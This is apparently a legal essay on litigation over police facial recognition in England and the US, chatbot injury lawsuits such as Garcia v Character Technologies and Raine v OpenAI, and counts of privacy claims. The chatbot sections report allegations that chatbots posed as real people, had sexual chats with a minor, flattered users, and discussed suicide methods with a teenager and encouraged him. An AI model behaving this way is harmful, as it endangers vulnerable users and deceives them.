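Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live facial recognition, cameras in a public place scan the faces of everyone who passes and compare them with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an officer starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a shop's security camera, and looks for similar faces in a database such as driving licence photos. The main English cases concern live scanning, while the American ones are mostly about arrests that followed a retrospective search.

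### Why people rarely use privacy torts against the police

In England a passer-by could in theory sue the police for misuse of private information. She would have to show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in her facial image, even on a public street. If she won, she might receive very little in damages, because the software deletes her data at once if it finds no match. If she lost, she would owe most of the police's legal costs.

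Someone challenging police facial recognition usually wants the police to stop or to follow stricter rules, so judicial review suits her better than a claim for damages. The Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public body to violate rights under the European Convention, and a judge who finds a violation can declare a whole policy unlawful. Judges can also cap the legal costs she would owe if she lost a public interest case. They award damages under the Act only if they consider it necessary, and the sums are usually small.

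Judges will not decide whether the police ought to use facial recognition. In the most recent case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) left "political, social or economic choices" to others.

In the United States, a privacy tort claim would usually fail because the intrusion tort hardly protects a face on a public street, and because state laws give cities and their police wide immunity from ordinary tort claims. Claimants instead use section 1983, an 1871 federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Most of these cases rely on the Fourth Amendment, which covers arrests as well as searches. Claimants who win can also recover their lawyers' fees. Section 1983 does not cover federal agents, and the Supreme Court has almost closed the separate route for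 suing them for damages.

### *Bridges*: a win for a man nobody had stopped

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 when he passed a South Wales Police van with facial recognition cameras. He came across the cameras again three months later at a protest outside an arms fair. The force may have scanned about 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

The High Court ruled against him in 2019, but it held that making a template of someone's face, unlike taking an ordinary street photograph, interferes with their right to private life, even if the police delete the template almost immediately.

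In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three grounds. The main one was that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. One category on the watchlist was "other persons where intelligence is required", and none of the force's documents set criteria for choosing locations. The interference with private life therefore did not meet the Convention's requirement that it be "in accordance with the law".

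The force had also written its data protection assessment on the mistaken assumption that scanning did not interfere with the right to private life, so it had not properly assessed the risks. And it had breached the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. The judges did not find that the software was biased, but the force had never tried to find out whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, which it treated as a trade secret, but the judges held that this did not excuse the force from its own duty.

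Bridges got a declaration but no money. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and resumed live scanning in 2022, the year the College of Policing published national guidance on watchlists and locations. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) also had the National Physical Laboratory test their software. In 2023 the laboratory reported that false matches did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between ethnic groups at the settings the police normally used. At looser settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. These changes were improvements, but they also gave other forces a template for a policy that would survive in court.

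### *Thompson and Carlo*: a loss on narrower ground

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras scanned Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station. Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. The officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes even though he showed several identity documents, according to Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported him.

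In May 2024 he and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, applied for judicial review. Carlo had begun to avoid protests and public events where police used the technology, though they had not misidentified her, according to the legal blog Inforrm. Only a victim of the alleged violation can sue under the Human Rights Act. The Met accepted that both qualified as victims, so Carlo did not face the standing problem that Americans have when a doorbell camera may have scanned them.

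No court ruled on whether the stop itself was lawful. The Met asked for time to review its policy and published a new one in September 2024. That December it agreed to pay Thompson an undisclosed sum, and he withdrew his claim about the old policy. The new policy no longer allowed the police to put victims on a watchlist, or associates of people already on one. Big Brother Watch credits the legal action with the change. But as Holgate and Farbey note, the Met had decided on a review in March, ten weeks before the two went to court. The lawsuit may well have influenced the new rules, but it probably did not start the review.

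The rest of the case was about the new policy. The claimants accepted that the police may use live facial recognition in principle. They argued only that the new policy, like the one in *Bridges*, gave officers too much discretion. The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

The judges asked whether the policy allowed arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions that depend on the will of an officer and not on rules. They contrasted it with the counter-terrorism powers in *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), under which an officer could stop and search someone on a hunch. The Met can use live scanning only in three situations:

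- at hotspots for crime or missing persons
- to protect critical infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be present.

The policy also limits who can go on each watchlist, and an authorising officer must decide that each operation is proportionate. The judges therefore thought the policy gave people an adequate idea of when the police might scan them.

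The claimants objected mainly to the definition of a crime hotspot. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon can qualify if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for its police command's area. The police can also take "operational experience" into account. The judges read this phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, which officers apply alongside crime data. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) calls this process "a far cry" from one officer's hunch.

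The definition of a hotspot is still broad. Because the police compare each hexagon only with others in the same command's area, even the safest part of London has hotspots. Since a hexagon can qualify on either measure, in principle up to half of them could. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, had calculated how much of London the policy opened to the cameras, but the judges refused to admit his reports because the policy's reach was not the legal question. On their reasoning, a clear rule can permit cameras in a very large area and still be "in accordance with the law", and whether it permits too much is a question of proportionality.

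The claimants did not raise proportionality, probably because Bridges, who had the same barrister, Dan Squires, had lost on that point. The court therefore never considered whether the Met needs to scan so many people. It did not look closely at discrimination either. The claimants brought no claim under the equality duty, one of the three grounds on which Bridges had won, and the judges thought they had only "faintly asserted" discrimination, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. A properly evidenced claim might still succeed.

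The judges also left two practical questions open. The Met may have used the same watchlist in two different places, although each list is supposed to fit a particular operation. They regarded this as a question about how officers had applied the policy, which was not before them. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those the Met has installed in Croydon, because doing so would be speculation.

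Thompson said he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for it. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, treated the ruling as approval of the technology itself, which the judges had been careful not to give, and called it "a significant and important victory for public safety".

### Wrongful arrests in Detroit and Kentucky

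In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. A detective put a photo of Williams in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him although she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

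Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. The city's police may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. The software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees the same picture will often repeat its mistake. In 2023, after a match and then a line-up, Detroit police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit. The settlement also requires training and an audit of every case since 2017 in which the police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

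These rules restrict how officers may use a match more strictly than anything the English judges have required, but they bind only one city. A judge might not have ordered them for Williams. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but had no standing to seek an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Someone arrested over one bad face match has the same difficulty. Carlo, by contrast, could challenge the policy for all of London without having been arrested.

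Individual officers can also claim qualified immunity, which shields them from damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. In practice the claimant usually has to find an earlier Supreme Court or appeals court decision on closely similar facts. The Supreme Court argues that officials deserve fair warning of what is illegal, and that constant fear of lawsuits would make them timid. Critics reply that officers hardly ever pay. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in 2014 that governments had paid about 99.98% of the money that claimants recovered from the police.

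Qualified immunity is harder to overcome when a technology is new because few earlier decisions involve that technology. Judges may also dismiss a claim because the right was not clearly established, without deciding whether the officer violated the Constitution, so the next claimant may have no precedent either. Cities cannot claim the immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation.

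That rule makes it hard to sue the city when a detective ignores its policy, as Alain Vizcay Osorio says one did in his case. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, department policy treats a match only as a lead and bars officers from relying on it alone to identify a suspect.

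In November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He held that the police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, had argued that the law was not clearly established, but Meredith denied him qualified immunity at that stage. Meredith saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

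Osorio still has to prove his case, and Kilmer can raise the immunity again when the facts are clearer. Kilmer can also appeal immediately, which is his best chance of avoiding a trial. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts and usually cannot make a right "clearly established" by itself, so another detective in Kentucky could still claim the immunity. If the appeals court for the region agreed with Meredith, its ruling would give officers in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee the warning that the doctrine requires, and future claimants could rely on it as precedent.

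Fargo, North Dakota, also faces a suit over an arrest linked to a facial recognition match. A committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of such matches in arrest warrants.

### Clearview: can a supplier share the state's exemption?

Police can buy access to a company's face database instead of building their own. A client of Clearview AI uploads a picture and gets back similar faces, with related data, from a database that now holds tens of billions of images. Clearview is based in the United States and sells to police and security agencies outside the UK, but its database includes images of people in the UK. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and served it with an enforcement notice.

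Clearview appealed, arguing that the Commissioner had no power over it. The GDPR excludes activities that fall "outside the scope of Union law". A British tribunal does not regulate how a foreign state fights crime, and Clearview argued that regulating the state's supplier would be "a kind of back door regulation" of the state. The First-tier Tribunal ruled for the company in 2023.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It ruled that the exclusion covers only activities that the EU's member states kept for themselves when they gave powers to the Union. The tribunal therefore did not think the exclusion concerned foreign states or their private suppliers, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains.

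Clearview's argument has some force, since a government that buys searches is affected if its supplier has to delete the data. But if a private company could use its customers' exemption, a state could avoid data protection law by paying a company to do what the law restricts. Tom West of Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case, made this point in the group's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*. EU legislators chose differently in the AI Act, whose national security exemption does extend to private contractors.

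The UK GDPR applies to a company with no British base if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The Upper Tribunal held that software can monitor people without a human watching, and that the law applies even if the company's clients do the monitoring. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

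The Court of Appeal listed Clearview's appeal for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. Privacy International argues that the appeal fails if Clearview itself monitors people, because the company does not claim an exemption for its own activities. No judgment had been reported by early December. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has still not decided whether the company broke the law.

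Private claimants also have a stake in this regulator's case. The right to compensation under the UK GDPR has the same limits as the Commissioner's powers, so if Clearview wins on the exemption, the people in its database lose their data protection claims too. If it loses, they could sue, though suing as a group would be very hard after *Lloyd* and *Prismall*. In the United States, the Seventh Circuit has vacated Clearview's $50 million class settlement, partly because a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

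### People whom the police scan but never stop

Thompson and Williams were paid because the police acted on a wrong match. That happens to almost none of the people the cameras scan. The Met scanned 4.2 million faces in one year, according to Big Brother Watch.

The right to private life covers police facial recognition scans, but English law gives it almost no weight when the person scanned is not on the watchlist and is not stopped. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal accepted that a scan interferes with private life but considered the effect on such a person negligible. It added that scanning other people too did not give the effect more weight.

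This makes sense if the only harm is what happens to each face, since the software deletes the template almost at once and no officer sees the person, but much less sense if the harm is that people stay away from protests because they expect cameras, a harm that depends on how widely the police use them. In *Thompson and Carlo* the judges accepted that scanning could affect freedom of expression and assembly, but thought that requiring officers to consider this before each operation was an adequate safeguard. The police therefore decide how much that harm matters, and a court is unlikely to interfere unless they ignore it.

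Americans in the same position have even less legal recourse. No federal appeals court appears to have held that scanning a face in public is a search under the Fourth Amendment. In a retrospective search, the software may compare a thief's picture with the licence photos of millions of drivers without their knowledge. To sue, a driver would have to show that the comparison had injured her.

Only legislation is likely to do much for these people. The Home Office closed a consultation on new rules for police biometrics in February 2026. Big Brother Watch reports that the government plans to put a legal framework before Parliament and has also committed to a five-fold increase in the use of the technology, which is already spreading to other forces. In August, eight civil liberties groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned introduction of live facial recognition, according to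 Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*.

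## Chatbot injury suits: a harm that reached the courts before the statute book

When 14-year-old Sewell Setzer died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, no American state had a statute on companion chatbots, and hardly any legislators had thought about what such a product might tell a child. His mother, Megan Garcia, therefore sued under ordinary tort law, as did the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. The chatbot companies cannot easily argue, as Amazon does about its doorbells, that lawmakers considered the matter and chose not to let people sue.

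### What the two families allege

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations, which she had to assume were true at that stage. Setzer began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia says that he was addicted within a couple of months, became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Some characters had sexual conversations with him, and many insisted they were real people when users asked. He was messaging one of the characters shortly before he died.

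Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety policies. In August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court in August 2025. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and encouraged him. By March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. OpenAI's own moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one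 week to launch the model, GPT-4o, a day before a Google event.

The complaint makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Adam's parents also seek compensation for their own loss in a wrongful death claim, and in a "survival" claim they seek what Adam could have recovered had he lived. The last claim, under California's unfair competition law, lets the Raines ask for an order requiring changes to the product.

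### How product liability law applies to a chatbot

Strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, developed around goods like cars and water heaters, so a family suing on that basis must first persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, but judges in the United States are still deciding the question.

Character Technologies argued that it provided a service, not a product. American courts have also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, for instance when a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. Conway found *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) more helpful. In that case, a Florida judge treated a ride-hailing app as a product because the claimant blamed its distracting design, not any idea it conveyed. Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims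 arise from defects in the app. Her examples included the lack of an age check, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

This distinction works well for an age check but badly for a character's declarations of love, because no employee wrote them. The company trained a model that tends to produce such sentences, so each one is both an expression and the result of a design choice. Conway did not have to resolve this at an early stage of the case, but a trial judge would, since it determines which parts of the chat logs a jury can blame the company for.

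The Raines must next show a defect, and they say that GPT-4o fails both of California's tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and they argue that no parent expects a homework tool to coach a child through a crisis. Under the second, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. This helps families a great deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about how its model behaves.

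Some of that evidence is public. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested the same model in conversations of several turns. The Raines argue that the original tests did not reflect how people like their son used the product.

To show that a safer design was available, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm, since it already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. The comparison shows that this was feasible, but not that it would have been safer. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may be worse off if it ends the conversation than if it keeps urging them to get help. Alerting a parent looks like a better alternative in Adam's case, though it would reduce other teenagers' privacy.

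OpenAI has since introduced such alerts, which could help the Raines' case. American courts usually don't let a claimant use a later safety improvement to prove fault, because that might discourage companies from making improvements. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

Causation is probably the hardest thing for the Raines to prove. They must show that the defect was a substantial factor in their son's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he began using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Raines argue in their complaint that the helpline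 messages were part of the problem, because they made the product look safe while it continued the conversation.

Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot should not owe a greater duty than a pastor. The Raines can reply that those pastors were accused of doing too little, whereas ChatGPT allegedly encouraged their son. A California jury can divide responsibility between the two sides by percentage and reduce the damages to match.

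OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and barred using it for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it. Altman had said publicly that teenagers used ChatGPT as a therapist, so OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such use.

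The failure-to-warn claims are simpler. Character Technologies argued that Garcia had to show she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's devices. Conway knew of no legal authority for that requirement and accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. A warning addressed only to the user would be less help to a family like the Raines, who say they could not see the conversations.

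If a judge decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, the families can still sue for negligence. Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company had a special relationship with Setzer, because such a relationship normally requires physical custody, as in a hospital. She found a duty on the broader ground that the company, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. Under that reasoning, almost any developer that knows of a danger in its model could owe a duty.

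### Free speech and immunity

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller had relied on its customers' rights to challenge a discriminatory law. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had doubted whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves its moderation decisions to AI.

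FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by a free-speech group, calls that analysis cursory and notes that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism is fair, because people read a chatbot's output as language, and a ruling that it is not speech would let a state punish a developer for answers about politics. But a court could accept that the output is speech and still allow some of these claims. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court let bereaved families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, because the First Amendment does not protect speech that knowingly helps someone commit a crime.

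The other possible defense is Section 230, the 1996 federal statute on users' posts. Conway's ruling does not address it, but OpenAI has invoked it against the Raines. The statute covers information provided by "another information content provider", which describes a Facebook post much better than an answer from OpenAI's own model. Character Technologies could have made a somewhat better argument, since users write the descriptions of many characters, but Garcia alleged that these characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

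Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the company had not directed its conduct at Garcia herself. She let the claims against Google proceed on the theories that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly assisted its maker. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the finding about Google's knowledge rests on employees' concerns about a model that Google decided in 2021 not to launch, and that the judge could not yet consider what Google did afterwards to correct the problem. The same limit applies to all of these rulings, since judges made them before seeing the defendants' evidence.

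### One settlement and a long queue

In January 2026, before a jury could decide Garcia's case, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The families in the related cases had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings did not give the terms, Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so it does not bind other judges.

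The Raines' case has slowed for a different reason. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court joined it with 11 others under one judge, a move OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused all the cases until that judge was appointed. Coordination saves families from paying for the same expert evidence twelve times and avoids contradictory rulings, but a family that was first in line now has to wait for the rest. At a hearing in July 2026, lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). No ChatGPT death case appears to have reached trial by early December.

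Some of the newer cases involve people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar state case, but did not decide whether the company was liable (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). OpenAI also faces claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These claimants have a harder case than the Raines on both duty and causation, because another person's crime harmed the victims.

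### Which safety changes followed the suits

Both companies made their products safer for teenagers in these years, but they were under several kinds of pressure at once.

| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | No suit yet | Character.AI's age rating rises from 12 to 17 |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, with wide press coverage | Character.AI adds crisis messages, time reminders and stricter settings for minors |
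| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; Texas's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
| April 2025 | Users complain about flattery; no suit | OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue; 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about child safety | OpenAI lists the safeguards it intends to improve |
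| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls and distress alerts |
| October 2025 | California enacts a chatbot law; senators propose a ban on AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| August 2026 | Dozens of suits pending | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

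The lawsuits deserve most credit for the timing of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI published its list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025), and parental controls followed within five weeks. The controls and the alerts closely resemble two measures the complaint demanded. OpenAI does not appear to have accepted the complaint's more intrusive demands, such as quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

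But the companies had already started making changes. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in late April 2025, four months before the suit, and added reminders to take a break in early August (Lawdragon, 2026). Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was the biggest change and the hardest to attribute. When it announced the ban, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators, not the suits. A defendant has good reason not to credit the people suing it, but the announcement also came about two weeks after California's law and a day after the senators' proposal.

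The suits were partly responsible for the press coverage. The families had the chat logs, and their complaints made long extracts public. Without those extracts, a reporter would have had only a grieving parent's account and a company's denial.

### The state attorneys general

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. In June the Florida Attorney General became the first to sue OpenAI on behalf of a state, and also asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts but share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's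 *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

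A state suing for deception has an easier task than the Raines because it has to show that the company misled consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A teenager's earlier risk factors therefore matter much less. The state can also seek civil penalties, which families cannot. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. A judge in a consumer protection case is unlikely to take on that kind of oversight.

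The states' allegations about flattery and simulated affection closely resemble those that families had been making since 2024, but their legal strategy comes from their litigation against social media companies. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The states would probably have turned to chatbots eventually, but the families had already collected much of the evidence for them.

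### Stopgap or trigger for legislation

The suits have been a poor stopgap for compensation. Garcia waited more than a year for a settlement, and the Raines are still waiting. In New Zealand, where an accident scheme replaces most injury claims, a family like theirs might have no claim. The suits did better as a stopgap for safety, because Character.AI made its first changes a year before New York's law on AI companions, one of the earliest, took effect in November 2025.

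The suits also helped bring about legislation. Garcia campaigned for California's companion chatbot law, which the governor signed in October 2025. In her written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) cited her complaint and Character Technologies' motion to dismiss it, so senators could read the company's argument that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot had told her son. Other events also contributed, including an August 2025 Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The report alarmed legislators who had never heard of Character.AI.

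Since January 2026, the California law has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A second California act, in force from the same date, bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously.

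California's legislators preserved tort claims by making the new remedies additional to existing ones. Congress could still preempt both. If it does not, a bereaved family in California can now rely on a breach of the statute without first arguing about whether a chatbot is a product. But the family must still prove that the breach caused the death, and OpenAI's lawyers can respond as they did to the Raines.

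## How many claims are brought, and do they deter?

The families suing chatbot companies have suffered terrible losses, and reporters follow their cases closely. Most people affected by an unregulated use of AI lose much less, for example when a shop scans their faces or a stranger posts a clip of them. Companies have reason to worry about these people only if enough of them sue or might sue.

### England: 13 privacy claims in a year

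England has the best figures. The High Court keeps a Media and Communications List for claims about defamation, privacy and data protection, and Inforrm publishes yearly counts from the court's electronic filing system.

| Year | All claims | Defamation | Privacy | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 373 | 147 | 41 | 126 |
| 2021 | 564 | 168 | 20 | 293 |
| 2022 | 202 | 130 | 22 | 21 |
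| 2023 | 213 | 111 | 17 | 22 |
| 2024 | 174 | 101 | 13 | 20 |

The privacy column covers claims for misuse of private information or breach of privacy. The totals also include harassment claims, injunctions, and applications to make a third party identify a wrongdoer.

The totals are a poor measure of privacy litigation, because more than half the claims in 2024 were for defamation. Data protection claims account for three quarters of the drop between 2021 and 2022. They fell from 293 to 21 after two rulings in 2021. *Warren* stopped most victims of hacking from recovering their litigation insurance premiums, and *Lloyd* ruled out a uniform payment for everyone affected. The timing suggests that lawyers had been filing these claims because of how they could fund them, and stopped when that funding ended. Privacy claims, already rare, also fell.

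Inforrm's annual series stops at 2024. Its weekly notes list two new claims, both for defamation, in one week of October 2025, none in a later week that month, and one defamation claim in a week of May 2026. These counts give no sign of a revival, but three weeks are too few to establish a trend.

The List also omits many claims. Celebrities suing over phone hacking file in a different part of the High Court, the Chancery Division, as Inforrm notes. Court staff assign each claim to one category even if it raises several issues, and a single claim can have hundreds of claimants, as *Farley* did. The biggest omission is the county court, where judges now send most small data protection claims. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025) reports 490,000 county court claims for the first three months of 2025, but it sorts them into broad groups like "other damages",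 so the privacy claims can't be separated out. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports a rise to a record 571,250 in the second quarter of 2026. If only one in 10,000 of those concerned privacy or data protection, the county court would have received more such claims in three months than the List did in all of 2024.

Justin Tivey and Georgina Jones, who defend companies against these claims at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, think claims have "dwindled to a relative trickle". But in *Boom or bust?* they also expect people to keep bringing them in large numbers, often in the hope of an early settlement. Both could be true if most claims end with a letter and a small payment. Claimants' lawyers have tried to avoid the small claims track by arguing that distress is a personal injury, and they attach psychologists' reports to support this. According to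 Tivey and Jones, these reports are often templates filled in after a short phone call.

Legal Futures' *Public sector and probate drive 7% rise in High Court claims* (2026) reports that some lawyers hoped to move data claims to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but that only about a dozen class actions of any kind began there in the second half of 2025.

### New Zealand: a handful of judgments

New Zealand has no comparable series for its two privacy torts, so the best substitute is a hand count of leading judgments. Nine stand out from 2000 to 2021, and claimants won four of them:

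- *P v D* (2000), in which a judge stopped a newspaper from reporting a public figure's psychiatric treatment
- *Brown v Attorney-General* (2006), in which the police had distributed leaflets identifying a convicted sex offender to his neighbours
- *C v Holland* (2012), about the camera above the shower
- *Henderson v Walker* (2019), about the company director's seized data.

The claimants lost in *Hosking* and *Peters*, in two cases against Television New Zealand, and in *Faesenkloet v Jenkin* (2014), where a man objected to his neighbour's security camera covering a driveway. None of the nine cases concerned AI. The list probably misses minor rulings, and it cannot include claims that settled.

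Cases in the Human Rights Review Tribunal need a separate count because they are brought under the Privacy Act, not the torts. The count would have to exclude the discrimination and health complaints that the Tribunal also hears. Without it, nobody can say how often New Zealanders litigate over privacy. One large award may matter more to a New Zealand employer than the number of claims. In *Hammond v Credit Union Baywide* (2015), the Tribunal ordered a lender to pay about NZ$168,000 for sending recruitment agencies a picture from a former employee's private Facebook page. The picture showed a cake she had iced with an obscene message about the company.

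### The United States: 559 opinions about AI

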